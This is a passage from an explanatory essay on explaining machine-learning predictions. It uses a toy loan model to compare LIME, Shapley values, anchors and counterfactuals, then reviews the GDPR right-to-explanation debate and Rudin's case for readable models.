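The weighted sum gives the refused applicant a score of 10, although the model gives her 15. It is wrong by exactly 5 points at every combination, because a weighted sum can't represent a bonus that the model gives only for income and job security together. It still accounts for 88% of the variation in the scores, so an explanation can fit well overall but miss an interaction that matters a good deal to the applicant.

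A very narrow kernel counts little except the original application and the three copies with one feature switched off. The surrogate becomes

g = −20 + 30·I + 20·J − 15·D

This one gives her the right score. Its coefficients are the same as gradient times input, and the constant of −20 subtracts the points that they count twice. But it gives an applicant with nothing a score of −20, while the model gives 0. Intermediate widths give results in between. For example, with straight-line distance and σ = 1, the coefficients are about (24.6, 14.6, −15) and the surrogate gives her a score of 13.6. All of these fits are correct, and the loan formula doesn't determine which width to use.

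### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide winnings among cooperating players. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) with first using his method to explain predictions. In this use, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a starting value.

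Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is i's average contribution over all orderings.

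In the loan model, job security can be added to four sets of the other features. Adding it to the empty set contributes 0, with weight ⅓. Adding it to income contributes 20 and adding it to debt contributes 0, each with weight ⅙. Adding it to income and debt together contributes 20, with weight ⅓. The weighted sum is 10, which is the Shapley value of job security from the zero reference. The same calculation gives 20 for income and −15 for debt.

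These equal the coefficients of the equally weighted LIME fit only because the model's interaction involves two features. If the formula had a term 20·I·J·D instead, that term would add 6.67 points to each feature's Shapley value and 5 to each feature's LIME coefficient.

Lundberg and Lee defended Shapley values by showing that they are the only additive attribution with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** this is completeness under another name, so the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
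- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution doesn't fall.

LIME's explanations have the same additive form, so any LIME explanation that differs from the Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The equally weighted fit violates local accuracy because it misses the applicant's score by 5 points.

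They also ran a user study in which one task used an imaginary sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, but only 2 for a patient with both. Participants divided the 2 points between the symptoms, and their answers agreed much better with Shapley values (1 point each) than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Because participants knew exactly how the score worked, this is a better standard than asking whether a heat map looks right. But the study shows how people think credit should be shared, not whether seeing Shapley values helps them understand an unfamiliar model.

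### Avoiding the exponential sum

The number of sets doubles with every feature. With 20 features there are over a million, and with 30 over a billion. One way out is to sample random orderings and average the contributions. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead uses LIME's regression, replacing its kernel with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features switched on and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when everything is on or everything is off, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both ends. With these weights and no penalty for complexity, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

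In the loan model, the other six combinations get equal weight, and the fit is (20, 10, −15) with a constant of 0 instead of −5. With 15 features, a combination with only one feature on, or only one off, gets 1,716 times the weight of a combination with seven on. Unlike LIME's kernel, this one therefore also gives a lot of weight to copies with nearly all their features off. KernelSHAP avoids the full sum by running the regression on a sample of combinations. In tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model runs than random orderings did for similar accuracy, but its answer is still an estimate.

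TreeSHAP removes the need for sampling when the model is a decision tree or is built from many trees. A prediction from one tree is the value at a single leaf, and whether an input reaches that leaf depends only on the features tested along the way. If the path tests five features, the others don't matter for that leaf. TreeSHAP goes through the tree counting how many sets of features of each size lead to each leaf, without listing the sets. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the depth of the tree, not exponentially with the number of features.

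When TreeSHAP reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found TreeSHAP's assumptions about the data unclear and wrote to Lundberg, who replied that the features follow the distribution "generated by the tree". TreeSHAP is therefore exact only under that definition of an absent feature.

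### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so every method in this family has to replace the features it removes with something. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compare 26 methods and find that each combines three separate choices: how to remove features, which of the model's behaviours to explain and how to summarise the results. Of these choices, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP differ only in how they remove features.

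The simplest option is a fixed reference. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a typical approved applicant who has I = J = 1 and D = 0, instead of an applicant with nothing. This reference scores 30. Income and job security are the same for both people, so removing them changes nothing, and the Shapley values are (0, 0, −15).

The other two options draw replacement values from data, and they differ only when features are related. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants have both income and job security, half have neither, and debt is equally common in both groups. The average score is then 7.5.

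- Marginal sampling draws the missing values without regard to the values that remain. It gives (10, 5, −7.5).
- Conditional sampling draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features that remain. Anyone with her income also has job security, so once the calculation includes either feature, the other adds nothing. The two share the credit, and the result is (7.5, 7.5, −7.5).

Lundberg and Lee defined their method with conditional sampling but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal sampling. *shapr* warns that this approximation can mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because it runs the model on implausible inputs. In the example, the model scores people with an income but no job security, although no such person has ever applied. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also objects that fixed references and marginal sampling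 give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data.

Conditional sampling has the opposite problem, because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. If the applicant's postcode is added to the data and always goes with income, then income, job security and postcode get 5 points each, even though the model ignores postcode. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that someone checking a model for a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They saw this in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional sampling gave the other seven non-zero attributions.

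They also describe a stranger failure, which occurs when nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, debt or value for any other feature. Any one of these values then identifies her, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering gets all the credit. Averaged over all orderings, every feature gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar people instead of exact matches avoids this, but somebody has to decide how similar they must be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on tables of data to estimate the distributions, which are usually unknown.

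The better option seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for. The 5 points are an error if she wants to know whether the lender's formula uses postcodes, but they are informative if she wants to know whether someone could guess a person's score from a postcode. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, drawing the replacements from a causal model of the data. Losing a job might then also lower the applicant's income, but somebody has to supply the causal model.

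### What the applicant would learn

The loan model now has six explanations of the same refusal. In each row, the total is the starting value plus the three attributions.

| Method | Starting value | Income | Job security | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, applicant with nothing | 0 | 20 | 10 | −15 | 15 |
| Shapley, typical approved applicant | 30 | 0 | 0 | −15 | 15 |
| Shapley, marginal sampling | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | −7.5 | 15 |
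| Shapley, conditional sampling | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 15 |
| LIME, equal weights | −5 | 20 | 10 | −15 | 10 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | −20 | 30 | 20 | −15 | 15 |

The first row shows how she got from 0 to 15. It is a reasonable account of the score, but it doesn't explain the refusal well because most of it is about what raised her score. The 10 points for job security also don't match any change that could happen to her, since losing her job security would lower her score by 20. The equally weighted LIME fit would give her the same information, but with the wrong score.

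The comparison with an approved applicant is more useful to her. It attributes the whole difference between them to debt, and she would reach the threshold of 20 by paying off a third of her debt. But the two zeros don't mean that the lender ignores income and job security. The narrow LIME fit shows that she would lose 30 points without her income and 20 without her job security. The two sampling rows compare her with past applicants in general, and she would need to know who they were to learn much from the numbers.

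A lender that would rather not discuss a feature can therefore choose a reference applicant who has the same value for it as the actual applicant, and the feature's attribution will be zero.

### Replies about the reference

Sundararajan and Najmi think the variety of Shapley values undermines the uniqueness theorem. The theorem allows only one way to divide the credit once v is fixed, but different versions use different v. They propose that the user explicitly state a fixed reference. They call this version Baseline Shapley and prove that it is unique under axioms about the model itself. A feature that the model never uses then always gets zero.

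Covert and colleagues defend conditional sampling instead, arguing that it is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also defend removing features in general as a case of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, much as the makers of integrated gradients appealed to how people assign blame. On this view, an explanation's dependence on a reference is no more a defect than it is in ordinary speech, where "why was I refused?" can mean "why was I refused when my neighbour was approved?" or "why was I refused when I was approved last year?"

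Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and that marginal and conditional sampling agree only if the features are independent. So two honest analysts can report different numbers for the same refusal. Stating the reference, as they recommend, lets a reader tell which comparison was made. That seems to work well for an analyst who can pick the comparison she wants, but it helps less when an applicant gets one set of numbers from the lender and can't ask for another.

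### Anchors

When an explanation is a weighted sum, it is unclear which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the sum with a rule, called an anchor. A rule qualifies as an anchor if the model gives the same output for at least, say, 95% of randomly altered inputs that satisfy it. The search starts from an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, testing candidates on fresh samples. It prefers the qualifying rule that covers the most inputs.

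For the refused applicant, "debt is 1" is an anchor over the eight combinations, because all four combinations with D = 1 score 15 or less. It wouldn't be an anchor if the altered inputs included high incomes, because an applicant with I = 2 and J = D = 1 scores 45. Anchors therefore depend on the choice of replacement values too. For a model of real loans, one anchor for the prediction "bad loan" was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

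In a test of anchors and LIME, 26 students predicted a model's outputs for new cases and could answer "I don't know". On a salary model, after seeing one explanation each, students with anchors answered 43% of the cases and got all of them right, while students with LIME answered 89% and got 68% of those right. On a model of reoffending, about 98% of both groups' answers were right, but the LIME group answered more than twice as many cases. So anchors made students more cautious, which helped on the salary model, where LIME had made them overconfident. Anchor rules get long close to a decision boundary. One borderline salary prediction needed nine conditions, which would apply to hardly anyone else.

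Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reject the claim that these methods can explain any model. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the set the auditor started with. If she knows only that the model is a decision tree, neither SHAP nor an anchor is informative. Both are informative if she also knows that the tree is shallow. An auditor working purely from outside may therefore need some assurance about the model before she can infer much from an explanation, even if the explanation is correct.

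### Uses on language models

Outside methods suit language models whose weights are private. They can, for example, attribute an answer to passages in the model's context, such as documents retrieved by a search program. Each passage is a feature, and removing it means deleting it from the prompt.

Suppose a model is given three passages. A and B both state the fact the user asked about, C is irrelevant, and the model answers correctly if it has A or B. Deleting any one passage changes nothing, so a LIME fit with a very narrow kernel gives all three a score of zero. Shapley values give A and B half the credit each. If the model had already learned the fact in training, both methods would give every passage zero, even though A and B support the answer, because the attributions show what the answer depended on.

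*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to prompts for writing and summarising code. An earlier method, TokenSHAP, deletes individual tokens and measures how much the wording of the reply changes. Another, SyntaxSHAP, groups the tokens by grammar. The paper's tool, FeatureSHAP, divides the prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each constraint. A developer who sees that a constraint got almost no credit can check whether the model ignored it or would have met it anyway.

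All of these tools need a number for v, and with a closed model they usually get it by comparing texts. Comparing wording can miss large differences in meaning. For example, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while changing only one word. Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt, so some of the measured change may be due to chance.

Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding irrelevant material to prompts, keeping only additions that left the output unchanged. FeatureSHAP gave the additions almost no credit and did better than random scores or a language model asked to assign the credit. This test is fairly easy, because one of the comparisons FeatureSHAP averages is between the full prompt and the prompt without the addition, and the researchers had kept only additions for which those two outputs match. They also surveyed 37 professionals,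 who found the explanations meaningful and felt more confident in judging the model's output, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

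## Explanations owed to the person affected: counterfactuals and the GDPR

Wachter and colleagues argue for counterfactual explanations on the grounds that people can act on a decision without knowing how the model works. An applicant refused a loan, for example, can pay off some of her debt and apply again. Wachter and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps the person affected understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

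Few applicants could use a full account of the model anyway. Even a small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades has 941 weights, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. Simplified accounts, such as LIME's surrogate models, involve a trade-off between how closely they match the model, how easy they are to read and how large a region they cover. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues knew of no research on how to convey these limits to lay people. A counterfactual avoids the trade-off because it contains only one claim about the model.

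They also draw on philosophical work on knowledge. If someone believes p but would stop believing it if q were false, then q explains the belief, even if q is a bad reason for it. For example, a person might trust somebody for being a Capricorn. In the same way, a counterfactual can correctly explain a refusal even when the model is badly designed.

A counterfactual protects trade secrets and reveals no data about other customers, so lenders have less reason to resist providing one. Wachter and colleagues therefore want controllers to provide counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, including those a person also took part in. They don't think the GDPR requires this.

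### What the GDPR says

The argument about the GDPR concerns a few short passages:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.
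- Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) require controllers to tell people about such decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and envisaged consequences. Article 13 applies when the data come from the person herself, and Article 14 when they come from elsewhere.
- Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to the same information on request.
- Recital 71 repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

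Recital 71 is the only passage in the GDPR that mentions an explanation of the decision. The recitals are a preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, but they aren't binding by themselves. Recital 71 also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a fully automated decision, so the refused applicant is a typical case if nobody at the lender reviews her application.

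### The dispute over a right to explanation

Two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told computer scientists in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions, so that someone could find out, for example, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. That question is about the whole model, so an explanation of one refusal might not answer it.

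Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that this claim failed to distinguish between different kinds of explanation. A lender can explain how its system works in general before or after making a decision, but it can normally explain a specific decision only afterwards. For example, it could tell all applicants in advance that it considers income, job security and debt, and that a low score leads to refusal, but it would have to assess an applicant before it could tell her that her debt decided the outcome.

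They then looked for a right to the second kind of explanation in three places. Article 22 lists its minimum safeguards without mentioning explanation, and recital 71 can't add a binding one. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to inform people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it has the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, and courts had read the corresponding right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive narrowly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed" about how the system works.

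Their best evidence is the drafting history. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation of the decision in the binding article. The Council's 2014 draft moved it to a recital, where it stayed in the final text. This suggests the legislators left it out of Article 22 deliberately. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accepted that courts might later count an explanation among the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

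Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both sides had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved". On their reading, a right to such information is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the applicant, who probably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which she must learn enough to exercise her other rights, for instance to tell whether she has grounds for a discrimination claim.

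They also rejected the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision. Machine-learning models generally give the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model explains every decision it makes. Anyone who has the loan formula can work out why the applicant scored 15. Selbst and Powles accepted that the GDPR doesn't demand a complete account, but they doubted that a partial one could be meaningful if it left the applicant uninformed about her own case.

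The argument from determinism works for the loan formula but is weaker for a large network, because nobody can give a complete account of one that people can understand. A lender could truthfully list the inputs and their average importance without the applicant learning that her job security counted only because she had an income. The functional test is more persuasive, since a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't tell what to contest. The two sides also disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, because the "right to be informed" is a right to an explanation of the system.

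The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Wachter and colleagues read the guidelines as favouring the narrow view. The guidelines describe Article 15(1)(h) as requiring information about envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". The Working Party suggested telling people which categories of data the controller uses, why these are relevant and how it builds a profile. But Selbst and Powles quoted a passage from the draft saying that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis the controller made it. The draft also made clear that a token human check doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Whether people have a right to an explanation stayed unsettled until *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025),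 in which the EU's Court of Justice found that right in Article 15(1)(h).

### Would the right help?

Edwards and Veale doubted that winning this argument would help most people much. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they looked for remedies in other parts of the GDPR, such as the rights to erase data and to move it to another service, data protection impact assessments, and certification. Their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) sets out the practical objections.

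People already had a right to ask organisations for their data, but few ordinary people used it. It worked mainly for journalists and for insiders who knew how a company organised its systems. A right to explanation would also leave each person to bring her own challenge, often without legal aid or the option of a class action. She might already have been harmed by the time she got an explanation.

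The explanation might not reveal the most important faults either. The refused applicant could learn that a third less debt would have been enough, but not whether the lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions. Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias.

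Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which the right to an explanation creates an illusion of remedy. They compared it to online consent, where people agree to privacy policies that they rarely read and can't negotiate. This is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but not against giving them. Edwards and Veale still wanted individual rights alongside other tools.

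Edwards and Veale also pointed to a French law that was more explicit than the GDPR. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 covers decisions by public authorities, including those in which an algorithm only assists an official. Under a 2017 decree, people can ask which parameters were applied to their own case and, where appropriate, how they were weighted. This is close to asking for a feature attribution. Edwards and Veale warned that weights are of little use if the inputs don't correspond to anything the person would recognise.

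### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, one keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from x. The program starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

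The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, measures how far people in the data typically are from the median for that feature. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot in that respect.

In the loan model, the target is a score of 20. Suppose every MAD equals 1. When λ = 0.01, the best altered application has an income of 1.11 and scores 18.3. When λ = 1, its income is almost 1.17 and it scores 19.98. As λ increases, the income approaches one sixth more than the original, which gives a score of exactly 20. A lender would need to round the income up, because it would still refuse an applicant who scored 19.98.

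The search changes only income because the distance adds up absolute differences, which favours changing few features. If it added up squared differences, which favour small changes to every feature, the nearest approved application would have income about 9.5% higher, job security 6.7% higher and debt 4.6% lower. This is harder to explain to the applicant and harder for her to act on.

Dividing by the MAD can also alter which change is nearest. If past applicants' incomes and job security typically differed from the median by 0.2 and their debts by 0.5, raising income by a sixth would be a distance of 0.83 and cutting debt by a third would be 0.67, so cutting debt would be the nearest route. However, a feature such as age can vary a lot between people without being easy for any one of them to change.

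Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible counterfactuals. Their network predicts a law student's first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would give an average prediction. When they measured distance with unscaled squared differences, the search returned fractional values for race. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, it returned impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling the distance and using absolute differences removed the impossible grades, leaving changes to the exam score and, for some students, race.

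According to the remaining counterfactuals, both black students would get an average prediction if they were white and had a somewhat different exam score. None of the counterfactuals for the three white students changed their race. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But race may matter even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on.

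### Two answers for the same applicant

The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with a third less debt, with a sixth more income, or with a quarter more job security. One decision usually has many counterfactuals, and a lender that gives only one can choose which fact to draw attention to. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points.

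These answers can differ greatly in usefulness. The applicant may have savings she could use to pay off debt but no prospect of a raise. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of telling someone that they would have gotten the loan if they were 50 or younger. The person can't change their age, but might be able to cancel some credit cards. Advice about actions that would lead to a better decision is called algorithmic recourse, and a counterfactual provides it only if the person can make the change.

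Recourse also depends on how a person's actions change the inputs, which the distance formula leaves out. The search changes one input and keeps the others fixed, but real actions often affect several at once. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays a sixth more but starts her on probation, so her job security falls to 0.5. Her score would fall to 8.3. If a promotion instead raised both her income and her job security by 10%, she would score 20.2 and get the loan, with a smaller rise in income than the counterfactual suggested.

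To give reliable recourse, the lender would therefore have to search over actions instead of inputs. It would need to know how each action affects all the features and how hard the action is for this applicant. Wachter and colleagues choose not to use such a causal model, arguing that an accurate one is hard to build and to explain to a lay person, and that counterfactuals are useful without it.

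This defence works well when the applicant wants to check her data. Suppose the lender recorded her debt as 1 when it was really 0.6. Correcting the mistake changes only that input, as the formula assumes, and raises her score to 21. If a counterfactual mentions debt, she knows to check that entry first. The defence is much weaker when she wants to change her circumstances, as in the example of the new job.

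The counterfactual also describes only the current model, which may change before she can act on it. If the lender raises its threshold to 22 while she pays off a third of her debt, it will refuse her again because her score will be only 20. She may well have taken the original statement as a promise, though it was true only of the old model.

She may also want to contest the decision on the grounds that the lender's reason was bad. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that people who ask why they were turned down want a justification as well as a cause. Górski likewise thinks the right to explanation should include a legal justification of the decision. A counterfactual can help by exposing a reason the lender would struggle to defend, such as age. But she can't tell from "you would have got the loan with a third less debt" whether the lender is right to give debt so much weight.

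### How far the GDPR shaped the methods

The GDPR had little influence on most of these methods. Gradient explanations, saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation all appeared before the EU adopted it. LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP came out in 2016 and 2017, when the law was already attracting attention, but their developers mostly emphasised trust and better models. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman themselves described explanation as an increasingly active area of research.

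The legal idea was not new either. The 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right to know the logic involved in automatic processing of their data. According to Edwards and Veale, even lawyers paid little attention to this right, and hardly anyone went to court over it. The GDPR's similar wording became important once machine learning was widely used.

Counterfactual explanations are the clearest case of the law's influence. Wachter and colleagues put the GDPR in their subtitle and organised their proposal around the data subject's interests. But they acknowledge that their search technique had precedents. In 2013, Martens and Provost looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". Other researchers were already computing the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, to show how easy networks are to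 fool.

Wachter and colleagues regard that calculation as a counterfactual, but the results make poor explanations. They usually change many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the altered image no longer resembles a real photograph to the network. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals for images need further research, so their proposal suits a loan application with a few meaningful entries much better than a picture of a dobermann.

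## The view that single predictions are the wrong thing to explain

The methods described so far take a model that people can't read and explain its outputs one at a time. Some critics reject this approach altogether. One group wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use readable models instead. Others say that researchers have never settled what people are supposed to learn from an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would rather work out what a network computes than list the inputs its output depends on.

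### A perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model for every input, it would be a readable copy of the model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't safely rely on it in any given case. She therefore wants models that are readable by design for high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment.

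An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the linear model could give weight to race just because it describes the effects of age and criminal history badly.

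Rudin also thinks saliency maps leave out too much. She shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph of a husky, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A map shows which part of the picture matters but not how the network uses it. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, so their readers would not notice the problem.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, reply that explanation methods aren't wrong just because they don't match every aspect of a model, since any simple description leaves things out and each method is correct about the aspect it describes. The refused applicant would have got the loan with a third less debt, although she can't infer anything about other applicants from this. By contrast, the equally weighted LIME fit gives the wrong score for every combination of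 her features. So Rudin's argument works well against a surrogate offered as a substitute for the model, but less well against a single true statement about it.

Rudin grants that an imperfect explanation can be useful. Her example is a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

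### What readability costs in accuracy

Many people accept black boxes because they assume that readable models are less accurate. DARPA's announcement of its research programme included a graph on which accuracy fell as models became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the graph had no units and no data behind it. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and each has a natural meaning.

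Her main example is a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people entered 1% of those incorrectly, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

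The comparison is weak evidence about modern machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin's evidence on credit is more relevant to the refused applicant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and an additive one that Rudin had helped build won a prize.

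She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, finding errors in the data and trying again, so readability made the final predictions more accurate.

Rudin offers a reason to expect good readable models elsewhere. Many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. This is a conjecture, and finding such a model can be computationally hard even if one exists. Still, the argument supports her suggestion that the law could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model is available. A weaker rule would require companies to report the accuracy of readable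 models for the same task.

A readable model also has to be public to help the person affected. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if its owner didn't keep it secret.

Rudin's case is much weaker for images and language. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes making part of the network readable. In the design she describes, a network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat and feathers with parts of training pictures, then adding up the similarities. These comparisons are steps in the computation, so the explanation isn't post-hoc. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network still learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two heads without learning what makes them alike.

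Nothing comparable exists for language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts most of Rudin's criticisms but argues that her choice between a black box and a readable model no longer exists in many fields, because a decision tree can't do a language model's work. Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities that experts have set in advance. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and the network would then assess eligibility. The claimant could challenge a particular link in the diagram.

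This is an untested design, and Leonelli calls the step from text to variables its least certain part. The design might suit decisions that depend on a short list of facts, but it wouldn't explain how a language model translates a poem or writes a program.

### What question does an explanation answer?

Readability is hard to define. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what this meant. It could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that one can prove things about how the model learns. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test. It may also fail the second, because linear models often need elaborate, hand-built features to match a neural network's accuracy. Even the sign of a weight can mislead. The weight linking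 vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age.

Lipton thinks people ask for explanations when a model's training objective differs from what they want. In one case he cites, a model correctly learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because they received more aggressive treatment, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. The model's accuracy on past patients did not reveal this danger. Lipton wants researchers to say which aim an explanation serves and show that it achieves that aim. He also warns against giving up accuracy too readily for a model that doctors find easy to trust, since it may help their patients less.

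Seven years later, Freiesleben and König still found many papers that followed the same pattern. Researchers call models black boxes, say that people need explanations for trust or debugging, present some mathematics, show attractive heat maps and beat other methods on a benchmark they invented. Freiesleben and König want researchers to start with a purpose, because the purpose determines how an explanation should be tested. For example, a search for counterfactuals should leave out the refused applicant's age if she wants advice, but include it if she wants grounds to contest the decision.

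The dispute over attention weights shows what can happen when an explanation has no definite purpose. As Chaszczewicz recounts, researchers gave a model one sentence saying that John had travelled to the garden and another saying that Sandra had, then asked where Sandra was. The model put the most attention on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. When the researchers moved that attention to "garden" in the sentence about John, the output hardly changed, which suggested that the weights didn't explain the answer. Critics replied that it was unfair to alter the weights separately for each input, and that a whole model trained to produce misleading weights couldn't make them differ as much. Later studies reached different verdicts for different language tasks. Chaszczewicz finds the same pattern in work on saliency maps and on networks that process graphs, where promising methods did badly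 in tests and researchers then disagreed about the tests.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanation methods to statistics such as the mean. A mean reduces a large data set to one number, and an explanation method reduces a complicated function to a few numbers. They say that such a summary has an interpretation if it makes an ordinary question precise and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactuals pass this test because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and anchors pass too. Feature attributions mostly fail. They are supposed to show which features are important, but the various methods give such different answers, as the six explanations of the applicant's refusal did, that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

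This last step seems too quick. The mean and the median of a set of incomes also differ, but both are useful because people know what each one measures. A slope measures the effect of small changes, and a Shapley value with a stated reference measures average contributions, which are less natural but still definite. The problem is that papers present both as answers to "Which features are important?", which is too vague to have a single answer.

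Mathematical proofs don't remove the vagueness. Bordt and colleagues describe a respectable way to justify a definition by listing the properties it should have and proving that only one definition has them. Defenders of Shapley values and of integrated gradients both argued this way, yet the two methods give different results when a model outputs the smaller of two inputs.

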